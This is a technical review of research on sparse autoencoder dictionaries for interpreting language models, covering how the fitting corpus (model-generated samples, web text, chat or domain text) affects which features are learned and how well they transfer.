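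First tokens were much less varied, partly because some models drew fewer of them. If each sample was as long as the sequences used in SAE training, GPT-2 drew about 865,000 first tokens and Gemma about 118,000. A model that imitates human documents well should also have low coverage, because those documents tend to begin with a limited range of words. To judge Gemma's 0.40%, we would need the same figure for an equal number of real documents.

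The KL column is hard to interpret. The calculation divides the model's probability for each possible first token by the share of samples that begin with that token. A language model gives every token some probability, but most tokens never came first in any sample, so their share is zero and the divergence is infinite. The finite values in the table must depend on some rule for those tokens, such as leaving them out or replacing zero with a tiny number. Cho and colleagues regard values below 2, which every model but Gemma reached, as evidence of good coverage, but the divergence would approach zero with unlimited samples drawn at the model's own probabilities.

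Both checks compare the samples with the model that generated them. They can reveal sampling faults, such as too few samples, but neither tests premise (a), that samples resemble real text.

### Agreement between seeds

Cho and colleagues mainly measured stability by the shared feature ratio between the two seeds. They used the one-to-one matching from Paulo and Belrose but matched only the decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On Pythia, they also fitted SAEs on samples from the other Pythia model.

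| Fitting text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own samples | 0.7145 | 0.2911 |
| Samples from the other Pythia model | 0.6887 | 0.2288 |
| Alpaca | 0.7138 | 0.2231 |
| Open-Instruct | 0.7134 | 0.2210 |
| FLAN | 0.6113 | 0.1283 |

On Pythia 2.8B, the model's own samples did clearly better than instruction data. The two seeds shared about 4,470 of 15,360 latents when fitted on samples and about 1,970 when fitted on FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, samples led Alpaca by 10 latents out of 14,336, which is a tie. FLAN did badly on both models, possibly because its text is out of distribution. Its repetition could also make a dictionary unstable, since FLAN puts existing datasets into a limited set of templates and the same phrases recur.

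The authors see further support for their hypothesis in the second row, since both models did better on their own samples than on the other's. The comparison with instruction data is evidence against it. Two Pythia models trained on the same corpus should write similar text, so if OOD text causes instability, each should score much higher on the other's samples than on instructions. Yet Pythia 1.4B scored lower on samples from the 2.8B model than on Alpaca or Open-Instruct, and Pythia 2.8B scored within 0.01 of its Alpaca and Open-Instruct results on samples from the 1.4B model. The larger model may write text too complex for the smaller one, which would explain the first result but not the second. Each figure also comes from a single pair of dictionaries, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

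Against web text, the samples mostly lost:

| Model | Own samples | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.5258 | 0.5405 | 0.5209 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 0.5517 | 0.5778 | 0.5789 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3881 | 0.3889 | 0.4229 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.1835 | 0.2222 | 0.2248 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.0914 | 0.1066 | 0.0936 |

The paper's text doesn't quite match these numbers. Cho and colleagues write that the samples scored lower for "most models", then in the next sentence that they scored lower than FineWeb or the Pile for all of them. The samples scored higher in only one of the ten comparisons, against FineWeb on GPT-2, and the difference of about 60 latents out of 12,288 is small enough to ignore.

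The paper attributes the losses to web text being diverse enough to cover what the model can do, and says that any OOD text it contains doesn't harm stability. This explanation is reasonable, but it undercuts much of the original argument that fitting on outside text is a likely cause of instability. If ordinary web text is not OOD enough to matter, the case against outside text rests on instruction data, which few people would choose for a base model's dictionary.

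They also suggest that the narrow range of first tokens may have made the samples less effective as training data, and propose choosing the first token uniformly or raising the temperature. The results across models give this explanation little support. Gemma had by far the lowest first-token coverage, yet it fell 0.018 short of the average of the two web corpora, compared with 0.027 for LLaMA 3.2 1B and 0.040 for LLaMA 3.2 3B. Both changes would also move the samples away from the distribution the model learned. If the first token were chosen uniformly from Gemma's 256,000 tokens, most samples would begin with a token that hardly ever begins a document.

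The web comparison leaves out Pythia, for which it would have been most informative. Pythia is the only family in the study that we know was trained on the Pile, so a seed comparison on Pythia would have tested the model's own samples against its actual pretraining corpus. Cho and colleagues did fit Pythia dictionaries on the Pile and used them in other results, but they report no seed comparison for them. They also trained GPT-2 dictionaries on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, but left them out of the seed comparison.

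### What the fake feature ratio measures

The hypothesis about spurious latents gets a measure of its own. Cho and colleagues ran each model on a million tokens of random sequences and called a latent fake if it was active on more than 10% of them. The fake feature ratio is the share of such latents in the dictionary. It was lowest for the sample-fitted dictionaries in five of the seven models, all except the two Pythia models. In the paper the ratios are percentages, between 0.03% and 0.60%. Multiplied by the size of each dictionary, they give these counts, averaged over the two seeds:

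| Model | Latents in dictionary | Fake, own samples | Fake, the Pile | Fake, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 14 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 14,336 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 18,432 | 35 | 54 | 50 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 16,384 | 68 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18,432 | 100 | 104.5 | 110.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14,336 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 15,360 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67 |

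Fitting on samples instead of the Pile changed the number of fake latents only slightly. On GPT-2, it reduced the count by 0.5 on average. The largest reduction, on LLaMA 3.1 8B, was about 20 latents out of 16,384. Even if all the fake latents are spurious, they can't be a major cause of the disagreement between seeds, because on the same LLaMA model about 0.4% of the sample-fitted latents were fake, while about 91% had no partner in the other seed's dictionary.

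The Pythia exception also raises a problem for the hypothesis. Cho and colleagues attribute it to Pythia's having trained only on the Pile, which overlaps heavily with the web corpora, so that web text is not out of distribution for it. But they explain LLaMA's and Gemma's lower seed agreement on samples in nearly the same way, noting that these models' pretraining data already includes web text. If web text is not out of distribution for LLaMA either, its lower fake ratio on samples needs another explanation.

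There is also a problem with the definition. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries on every token, even when the input is nonsense. If $r_i$ is the share of random tokens on which latent $i$ is active, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i = K,$$

assuming that at least $K$ entries are positive on each token. Every TopK dictionary with the same $K$ therefore responds to random input exactly as much as any other. The fake feature ratio depends on how concentrated those responses are. Suppose $K$ is 48. In one dictionary, the same 48 latents are active on every random token, so it has 48 fakes. In another, 1,000 latents are each active on 4.8% of random tokens, so it has none. Nothing about the second dictionary makes its latents truer to the model.

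The 10% threshold comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had a different concern, that some latents are active very often but hard to interpret and that the usual averaging of interpretability scores over latents hides this. A latent can be hard to interpret and still correspond to something in the model.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, are artefacts of training. Using an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. So dense latents seem to reflect something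 in the activations themselves.

They then identified what many of the frequent latents track. Some track a token's position in the text, paragraph or sentence. Some track parts of speech, and others raise or lower the probability of every token that starts with a particular letter. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing that pair changed that uncertainty much more than removing random latents did.

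Several of these would probably be active on random tokens as well, because a random token still has a position in the text and a model reading gibberish is likely to be uncertain about what comes next. Sun and colleagues measured frequency on ordinary text and Cho and colleagues on random tokens, so how far the two groups of latents overlap is unknown. Measuring each latent on both kinds of input would help to separate the two groups. If a latent is active on 30% of random tokens and 0.1% of real ones, it may well be a quirk of the SAE. If it is active on 30% of both, it more likely tracks something that is always present, though the fake feature ratio counts it as fake too.

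Frequent latents may also affect the seed comparison. The workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace spanned by the frequent latents stays much the same when the random seed changes, but the individual latents do not. Two dictionaries could therefore capture the same part of the model's activations with different sets of directions, and those latents would count as orphans in the shared feature ratio. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes changing the sparsity penalty to make such latents rarer. A reader objected that if the latents are the basis of a real dense subspace, breaking them up could move the dictionary further from the model's features even as interpretability scores improve.

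### Reconstruction and classification on real text

Other experiments in the study come closer to testing whether a dictionary fitted on samples works on real text. Cho and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss, along with the squared error and explained variance. They did this on five corpora: the Pile, FineWeb, OpenWebText, TinyStories (simple children's stories written by OpenAI models) and the model's own samples. The plotted results cover GPT-2, Gemma and the three LLaMA models, with one seed each.

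The FineWeb dictionaries did worst, with a significantly larger rise in loss and weaker results across corpora. Dictionaries fitted only on the model's own samples reconstructed activations on real text about as well as those fitted on the Pile, a standard web corpus. This is the study's best evidence for using generated text. The two web corpora gave clearly different results, so "web text" is not a single baseline.

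An SAE can reconstruct activations well on these corpora and still have the wrong latents. In a synthetic experiment with known true features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. Missing latents for rare subjects would also barely change average scores.

The classification tests, known as probing, used labelled real text from SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), Yelp Polarity (the same for Yelp reviews) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). Cho and colleagues averaged the reconstructed activations over the tokens of each text and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the average. The sample-fitted dictionaries had the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on CoLA.

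The sample-fitted dictionaries won in 12 of the 18 combinations, twice as many as expected by chance with three fitting corpora, but most of the wins were tiny. In eight of the twelve, the lead over the better web corpus was under half a percentage point, and on CoLA with LLaMA 3.2 3B it was 0.01 points. The largest differences were losses, such as on SST-2 with Gemma, where the sample-fitted dictionaries scored 77.3% and the FineWeb ones 83.9%. Averaged over the 18 combinations, accuracy was 81.0% for samples, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile.

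The CoLA results are also weaker than they look. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are labelled acceptable, so always answering "acceptable" would score around 70%. The sample-fitted dictionaries averaged 72.0% and the web-fitted ones 70.2% and 71.1%. With scores this close to that baseline, it is doubtful that winning every comparison shows much about what the dictionaries learned.

Probing is an imperfect test of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes built on SAEs did not consistently beat baseline methods in difficult conditions. Cho and colleagues trained these classifiers on reconstructed activations, so the accuracy reflects how much information survives reconstruction and is weak evidence of whether individual latents match the model's features. Both sets of tests suggest that fitting on samples did little or no harm to overall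 reconstruction quality for these models.

### Whether the latents are the same

None of these experiments compares a sample-fitted dictionary with a web-fitted one latent by latent. The study's shared feature ratio is always computed between two dictionaries fitted on the same corpus, so it measures whether the result is repeatable. Two training runs with different seeds could learn the same features and still miss half of those active on real text.

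Agreement between SAEs trained on the same corpus can tell us little about agreement between SAEs trained on different corpora, as an earlier experiment by the study's lead author, Seonglae Cho, shows. For *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (February 2025), Cho trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, varying the corpus, seed, dictionary size, SAE design and sparsity. With 12,288 latents, two SAEs trained with different seeds matched on 54.9% of latents when both were trained on OpenWebText and on 55.7% when both were trained on TinyStories. But SAEs trained on different corpora matched on only 15.5% of latents.

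The other pairs of corpora also matched much less than two seeds did. The Pile and RedPajama, another large pretraining corpus, shared 29.5% of latents, and OpenWebText and RedPajama shared 23.6%. TinyStories shared 11.5% with the Pile and 6.2% with RedPajama. These figures are probably too high, because *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour and lets several latents share a partner. The post covers a single small model, and GPT-2 itself generated none of its corpora. TinyStories is the only one written by language models, but its vocabulary is deliberately simple, so its poor match may be due more to that simplicity than to its being generated.

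For FaithfulSAE, the equivalent test would match a dictionary fitted on GPT-2's samples with one fitted on the Pile or OpenWebText, using the same settings. If the match came close to the 0.52 to 0.54 that two seeds reach on a single corpus, then replacing real text with samples would change the dictionary no more than changing the random seed does. If it fell to 0.2 or 0.3, the samples would differ from real text about as much as one web corpus differs from another. Researchers would still have to choose which corpus to trust, and the samples would be a poor substitute for a particular pretraining corpus.

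Cho and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps in their work. They tested no instruction-tuned or reasoning models, which are the ones people mostly use and whose samples are least like web text. They also did not examine whether individual latents in their dictionaries are interpretable, or test whether removing the "fake" ones improved anything. No replication or follow-up seems to have appeared by October 2026. They released their trained SAEs and generated corpora, so someone could probably compare sample-fitted and web-fitted latents directly without training anything new.

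## How the training text decides which features a dictionary learns

Premise (b) is that a dictionary will learn the features real text uses if its fitting corpus resembles real text. Nobody appears to have matched latents fitted on a model's samples with latents fitted on web text, but several groups have kept the model fixed and changed the text. In these experiments, a dictionary fitted on the wrong kind of text usually reconstructs activations reasonably well, but it tends to lack latents for things that were rare in its corpus.

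### Competition for latents

Training allocates a fixed number of latents to where they lower the average loss most, so a rare feature competes with other uses of the same latents, including finer descriptions of features the dictionary already covers. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with a toy feature whose values lie on a circle instead of along one direction. An L1 SAE can describe the circle with a few latents, but adding more lets each one cover a shorter arc and lowers the loss slightly further. If such a feature is common, training may keep assigning latents to it instead of to rarer features.

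*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, describes a similar problem. Very rare features are hard to learn, and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. By default, the benchmark gives the $i$-th most common feature a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a few features are very common and many are rare. It uses this distribution because concepts in natural data follow power laws of this kind.

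Many latents seem to track common words and phrases. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that single tokens activated 76% of the latents in a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2. Reconstruction error was also lower for more frequent phrases. Only a minority of the latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these showed more interesting semantic behaviour. This is fairly encouraging for generated text, since a model's samples contain many of the same common phrases as its corpus. The latents most at risk are probably among those that responded to none of the common sequences.

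The corpus can also merge features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the fitting data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. Suppose that $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, standing for a bold heading and the colon after it, and that every sample contains both or neither. The dictionary could use two latents, but one latent with direction $(g+h)/\sqrt{2}$ is just as accurate and sparser. On a real document with a bold heading and no colon, the best this latent can do is output $(g+h)/2$, which leaves an error of

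$$\left\| g - \tfrac{1}{2}(g+h) \right\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

or half of the squared length of $g$. Because machine-written replies repeat the same formatting habits, features that often come apart in human writing could end up in one latent.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

The best measurements of how rare a concept can be and still get a latent come from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase naming a concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

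They then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. A latent counted as alive if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

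| Latents | Share dead | Alive latents | Concept frequency for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly under once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly under once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | slightly under once per 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the amount of text, so if a corpus mentioned a concept a tenth as often, getting a latent for it would take about a hundred times as much compute.

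A model's samples can easily be that far off. In Kwon and Zou's samples, DeepSeek wrote about religion over 90 times as often as GPT-OSS. If the two models wrote about the same religious subjects in the same proportions, a dictionary fitted on GPT-OSS's text would need correspondingly more alive latents than one fitted on DeepSeek's to cover those subjects equally well.

A lack of rare subjects in the training text may matter much less for small dictionaries. FaithfulSAE's TopK dictionaries have 12,000 to 18,000 latents. If the rule carries over to them, which is a guess, a concept that appears less than about once in that many tokens would seldom get a latent, even from real text. The samples could then lack many rare subjects without making the dictionary worse than one of the same size fitted on web text. This may partly explain why the sample-fitted dictionaries reconstructed real text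 so well, so the result may not hold for dictionaries with millions of latents.

A dictionary can represent a concept without giving it its own latent. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify together. Such a dictionary could reconstruct the activation well, but a search for a New York City latent would find nothing.

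Templeton and colleagues acknowledge a confound. Their fitting text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The model may represent some concepts only weakly because they were rare in pretraining, in which case fitting on the model's own samples would do little harm. If frequency in the fitting text matters instead, samples that omit a concept will produce a dictionary that omits it too. Separating the two explanations requires fitting dictionaries for the same model on different texts.

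### The refusal-direction experiment

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite a 2024 experiment of this kind as evidence that general-purpose dictionaries miss concepts that matter for particular uses. The experiment compared two SAEs trained on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. One was fitted on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same L1 design, and each trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers put both corpora in Qwen's chat format, wrapping each Pile document as a user instruction, so the presence of the format could not explain any difference between the SAEs.

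They then evaluated each dictionary on both kinds of text:

| Fitted on | Evaluated on | L0 | CE loss recovered | Rise in CE loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS chats | LMSYS chats | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |
| The Pile | LMSYS chats | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| LMSYS chats | The Pile | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |

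Each dictionary explained about 6 or 7 points less variance on the other's training corpus than the dictionary fitted there, despite using more latents per token. CE loss recovered understates the gap. On the Pile, it fell only from 97.1% to 93.7%, but the damage to the model's predictions more than doubled, from 0.280 to 0.616. Each score averages only 20 examples of 2,048 tokens, so the smaller differences may be noise.

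The gap was much wider for one particular concept. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in chat models' activations, which is closely connected to whether the model declines a request. It is a good test for an SAE because researchers can compute it without one. They take the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions and subtract the mean at the end of harmless ones, here with 64 pairs:

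$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

When the SAE reconstructs both sets of activations, the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, and the reconstructed direction is a sum over latents,

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i ,$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the mean activation of latent $i$. The size of the bracket shows how much latent $i$ contributes. The researchers kept the $k$ latents with the largest brackets, refitted their coefficients to bring the sum as close as possible to $r$, and measured the remaining error $\|r - \hat{r}\|^2 / \|r\|^2$ for each $k$.

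It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to beat one latent from the chat dictionary. The two most important latents in the chat dictionary were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile dictionary, the top two were active mostly on formatting tokens at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction responded to harmful words wherever they appeared. When the researchers intervened on the model, the closest chat latent also influenced refusals more than the closest Pile latent. They suggest that web text often mentions harm but seldom contains a harmful request, so a dictionary of this size has too few latents to devote one to such requests.

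To find out whether the text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained the same pair of SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which had no chat training, and compared all four with the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE fitted on chats with the base model reconstructed the direction better than the SAE fitted on the Pile with the chat model, even though it was fitted without any activations from the chat model. This is fairly strong evidence that a feature's frequency in the fitting text matters on its own, since the Pile SAE missed a direction that the chat model clearly has.

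It is less clear what the experiment implies for generated text, because the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different models and are not Qwen's own samples. The researchers suggest that replies from Qwen itself might improve the results, but they did not try this. A dictionary fitted only on the users' instructions, with just 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did, so the human-written prompts alone were enough for this concept. A researcher who generates replies to a good collection of real prompts would have those prompts in the corpus, but one who samples from the start token would depend on the model writing harmful requests unprompted.

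The experiment used one very small model and one SAE design, with one training run per corpus. A wider dictionary fitted on the Pile might also have found the refusal concept, as Templeton and colleagues' rule would predict.

### Feature splitting on a narrow corpus

Templeton and colleagues show that features split as dictionaries get larger. Their smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Training on a narrower corpus can also split features, even if the dictionary stays the same size, because finer distinctions within the corpus's subject then reduce the training loss more.

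Suppose the activations on tokens about heart disease are (10, 3) and those on tokens about lung disease are (10, −3). One latent for disease in general, with direction (1, 0), reconstructs both as (10, 0) and leaves a squared error of 9. Two latents, one for each, leave no error. Suppose also that the dictionary has nothing for maritime law, so that each token on that subject has an error of 100, which one latent would remove. The dictionary has one latent to spare and can either split the disease latent or cover maritime law. In both cases, one latent is active on each of these tokens, so the choice depends almost entirely on the average error that each option removes:

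| Corpus | Disease tokens | Maritime-law tokens | Error removed by splitting | Error removed by a maritime-law latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Medical text | 20% | 0.0001% | 1.8 | 0.0001 |

With these numbers, training favours the split over the maritime-law latent whenever disease tokens are more than about 11 times as common as maritime-law tokens. Medical text would therefore favour the split, and web text would favour the maritime-law latent.

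Splitting makes dictionaries harder to compare, because one-to-one matching would pair the general disease latent with only one of the narrow latents and count the other as an orphan. A low shared feature ratio between a sample-fitted and a web-fitted dictionary could therefore mean either that one lacks features or that the two divide the same features at different levels of detail.

GPT-OSS's unprompted output contains a lot of programming and mathematics, so a dictionary fitted on it would probably have fine-grained latents for those subjects and only coarse latents, or none, for much of the rest. That might suit someone who mainly wants to study how the model writes code.

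### Dictionaries for a single domain

O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should exploit this effect. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions with answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these with SAEs from Gemma Scope, an earlier public set for Gemma 2 trained on much broader text. At the same sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance and damaged the model's predictions less.

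The medical dictionary's latents were also more specific. They included latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the use of the enzyme catalase to tell bacteria apart. Examples from a Gemma Scope dictionary on the same kind of text included latents for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues chose which latents to show, so the examples illustrate a difference but don't measure it.

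The SAEs also differed in what they failed to reconstruct. If a linear function of the activation can predict an SAE's error, the SAE has missed directions that it could in principle have learned. The Gemma Scope SAEs' errors were more linearly predictable than those of the medical SAEs, as one would expect if the broad dictionaries had run out of latents for medical concepts.

The comparison favours the specialised dictionaries in some ways. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 49 million of the corpus's roughly 50 million tokens, which would leave only about a million for testing on unseen text. About 94% of the examples came from a single source of medical entrance exams, and every example had the same layout. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning the style of exam questions, which doctors' notes and patients' messages don't share. A dictionary fitted and tested on a model's own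 samples could get an inflated score in the same way, because both sets of text would share the same patterns. O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the company Parsed, recommend domain-specific dictionaries in general, but their evidence covers only medicine.

### Filling gaps in a general dictionary

A less drastic remedy is oversampling, which means adding extra text on a subject to a general corpus. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team added synthetic text about bioweapons and found that the dictionary learned more features related to them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes on such experiments, presents its results as preliminary, like findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting. In a later experiment, the team found that classifiers built on an oversampled dictionary detected bioweapons text better. Adding synthetic text can therefore at least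 increase coverage of a chosen subject, if the researcher knows which subject to choose.

The format of the added text may matter too. In its summary of work on SAE-based bioweapon classifiers, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) notes that performance may degrade when the texts used for the language model, the SAE and the classifier differ in format. It adds that these classifiers could generalise well to the same kind of data in other languages, although the task depends mostly on vocabulary.

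Another option is to add to a finished dictionary. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) propose training a small second SAE on text from the new domain to predict the first SAE's error, $x - \hat{x}$, from the same activation $x$. When researchers use the dictionary, they add the two SAEs' outputs, and the original latents stay unchanged.

Koriagin and colleagues trained a general SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web text, with about 50 latents active per token. They then trained a second SAE for each of three domains on a billion tokens of text, with 1,024 latents and about 5 active per token. The table shows the explained variance on each kind of text.

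| Text | General SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717 to 0.719 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |

The first column shows how much a dictionary can lose on real text unlike its fitting corpus. The dictionary lost little of its explained variance on formal political speeches in English but over a third on Russian. The model's cross-entropy loss on Russian was 4.7 with the reconstruction in place and 2.1 after the addition. The same method applied to Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, showed a much smaller drop on Russian, where the dictionary explained 0.657 of the variance, compared with 0.672 on general text. A change of language therefore does not always make a dictionary much less accurate.

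Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the new domain is simpler, but it can ruin the rest of the dictionary. After Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned on UN debates, the explained variance rose to 0.850 on the debates but fell to 0.515 on general text. In a smaller 2024 experiment on Google's Gemma 2B, with 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject, fine-tuning hardly changed the latents, and people would have interpreted them the same way from the texts that activated them. Fine-tuning still recovered slightly more of the model's performance on textbooks than a second SAE trained on the original SAE's errors. The second SAE found rarer and newer features, and raters who did not know which method had produced each latent judged the second SAE's features more specific to the subject. The amount of text may explain why the two fine-tuning results differ, since Koriagin and colleagues used at least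 a hundred times as much.

These repairs could help someone who has a dictionary fitted on generated text and a modest amount of real text, because the second SAE would learn whatever the generated text had left out. Someone with no real text could prompt the model to write about the missing subject, but neither study tested whether the resulting latents hold on what people write about it. A large rise in the general dictionary's error on a new kind of text suggests that it lacks latents for that text, but a small rise does not rule out that a few rare concepts are missing.

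### The corpus compared with other choices

The choice of corpus seems to affect a dictionary more than most other decisions do. In the GPT-2 small experiments of *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, two dictionaries of the same size fitted on the same corpus always matched better than two fitted on different corpora, even when the same-corpus pair differed in sparsity or design. On OpenWebText, for example, three SAE designs matched each other on 54% to 60% of latents, and dictionaries with 16 and 64 active latents per token matched on 43%.

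Rare concepts can't explain all of this. These dictionaries had 12,288 latents, so by the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet they would have room only for fairly common concepts, most of which should appear in any large web corpus. Yet the dictionaries fitted on the Pile and RedPajama matched on only 29% of latents, around half the rate for two seeds. Splitting may be part of the explanation, since the corpora contain common subjects in different proportions. If so, a sample-fitted dictionary could match a web-fitted one poorly even when the samples cover every common subject.

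Dictionaries trained with different seeds tend to disagree more as they get larger, and any such comparison has to allow for this. In the same post, two seeds on OpenWebText matched on 83% of latents in a dictionary of 3,072 and on 55% in one of 12,288. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and found that dictionaries with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% across seeds. In a dictionary that large, most individual latents depend on the random start, so finding a latent in a web-fitted dictionary but not in a sample-fitted one is weak evidence about the samples. The refusal-direction experiment avoids this problem because it tests how well each dictionary represents a known concept.

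The mixture of activations can change a dictionary even when the text is the same. Ghosh and colleagues streamed web text through three models and selected activations for training in two ways. Random selection preserved the proportions of the stream, while farthest-point selection picked activations as different as possible from those already chosen, which favoured unusually long ones. With 5 million activations kept from Gemma 2 2B, the farthest-point selection had an average length 29% greater than the stream. Dictionaries trained on farthest-point selections generally reconstructed activations less well, but in 79% of comparisons a language model could describe their latents more accurately. A model's samples also have unnatural proportions, so a dictionary trained on them could likewise have latents that are easy to label but give a poorer account of the model on ordinary text.

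The amount of training text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller runs with their 500-million-token reference, using 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Strict matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. FaithfulSAE's generated corpora had about 100 million tokens for dictionaries of similar size. At that scale, too little text would probably cause some of the mismatch between a dictionary fitted on samples and a well-trained one fitted on web text, regardless of the text's source.

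## Applying a base model's dictionary to its chat version

Fitting a new dictionary for each fine-tuned version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply the base model's dictionary to its chat version, or to a version fine-tuned for a particular task. There is much more evidence on this practice than on dictionaries fitted on model-generated text, but most of it concerns a change in the model rather than in the text.

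### New text and a new model

The distribution of activations, $P_X$, can change because the model reads new text or because its weights change. If only one of these changes, any loss in a dictionary's quality comes from that change.

Using a dictionary on real text after fitting it on a model's samples changes only the text. Success with a new model on the same text can't show that this will work, because the tokens, including those about rare subjects, haven't changed. It can show how far activations may move before a dictionary's scores suffer, and it matters directly to anyone who wants to apply a dictionary fitted on a base model's samples to the chat model. Applying a base dictionary to a chat model's conversations changes both the text and the model, so one score can't show which change lowered it.

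### Base dictionaries on Mistral and Qwen

The best-known result on applying SAEs to a different model dates from July 2024, and *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) starts from it. The 2024 study fitted separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, at a middle layer and all on the Pile, then ran each SAE on the other version's activations. The table gives the results on the chat models' activations for 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, excluding the fewer than 1% of tokens whose activation vectors have extremely large norms.

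| Chat model | Dictionary from | L0 | CE loss recovered | Rise in CE loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |

They concluded that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. The cross-entropy loss supports this, but the explained variance supports it less well. On Mistral, the base dictionary explained 8 percentage points less variance than the chat dictionary while using a quarter more latents per token.

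On Qwen, the base dictionary explained 17 points less variance but damaged the model's predictions less. One possible reason is that Qwen's chat version predicts the Pile worse than its base version does, with a loss of 2.99 against 2.29. A dictionary fitted on the base model may fail to reproduce part of what chat training added, which would make the chat model behave more like the base model and predict web text better. If so, the smaller damage comes partly from removing what someone studying the chat model would want to find.

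### Where transfer fails

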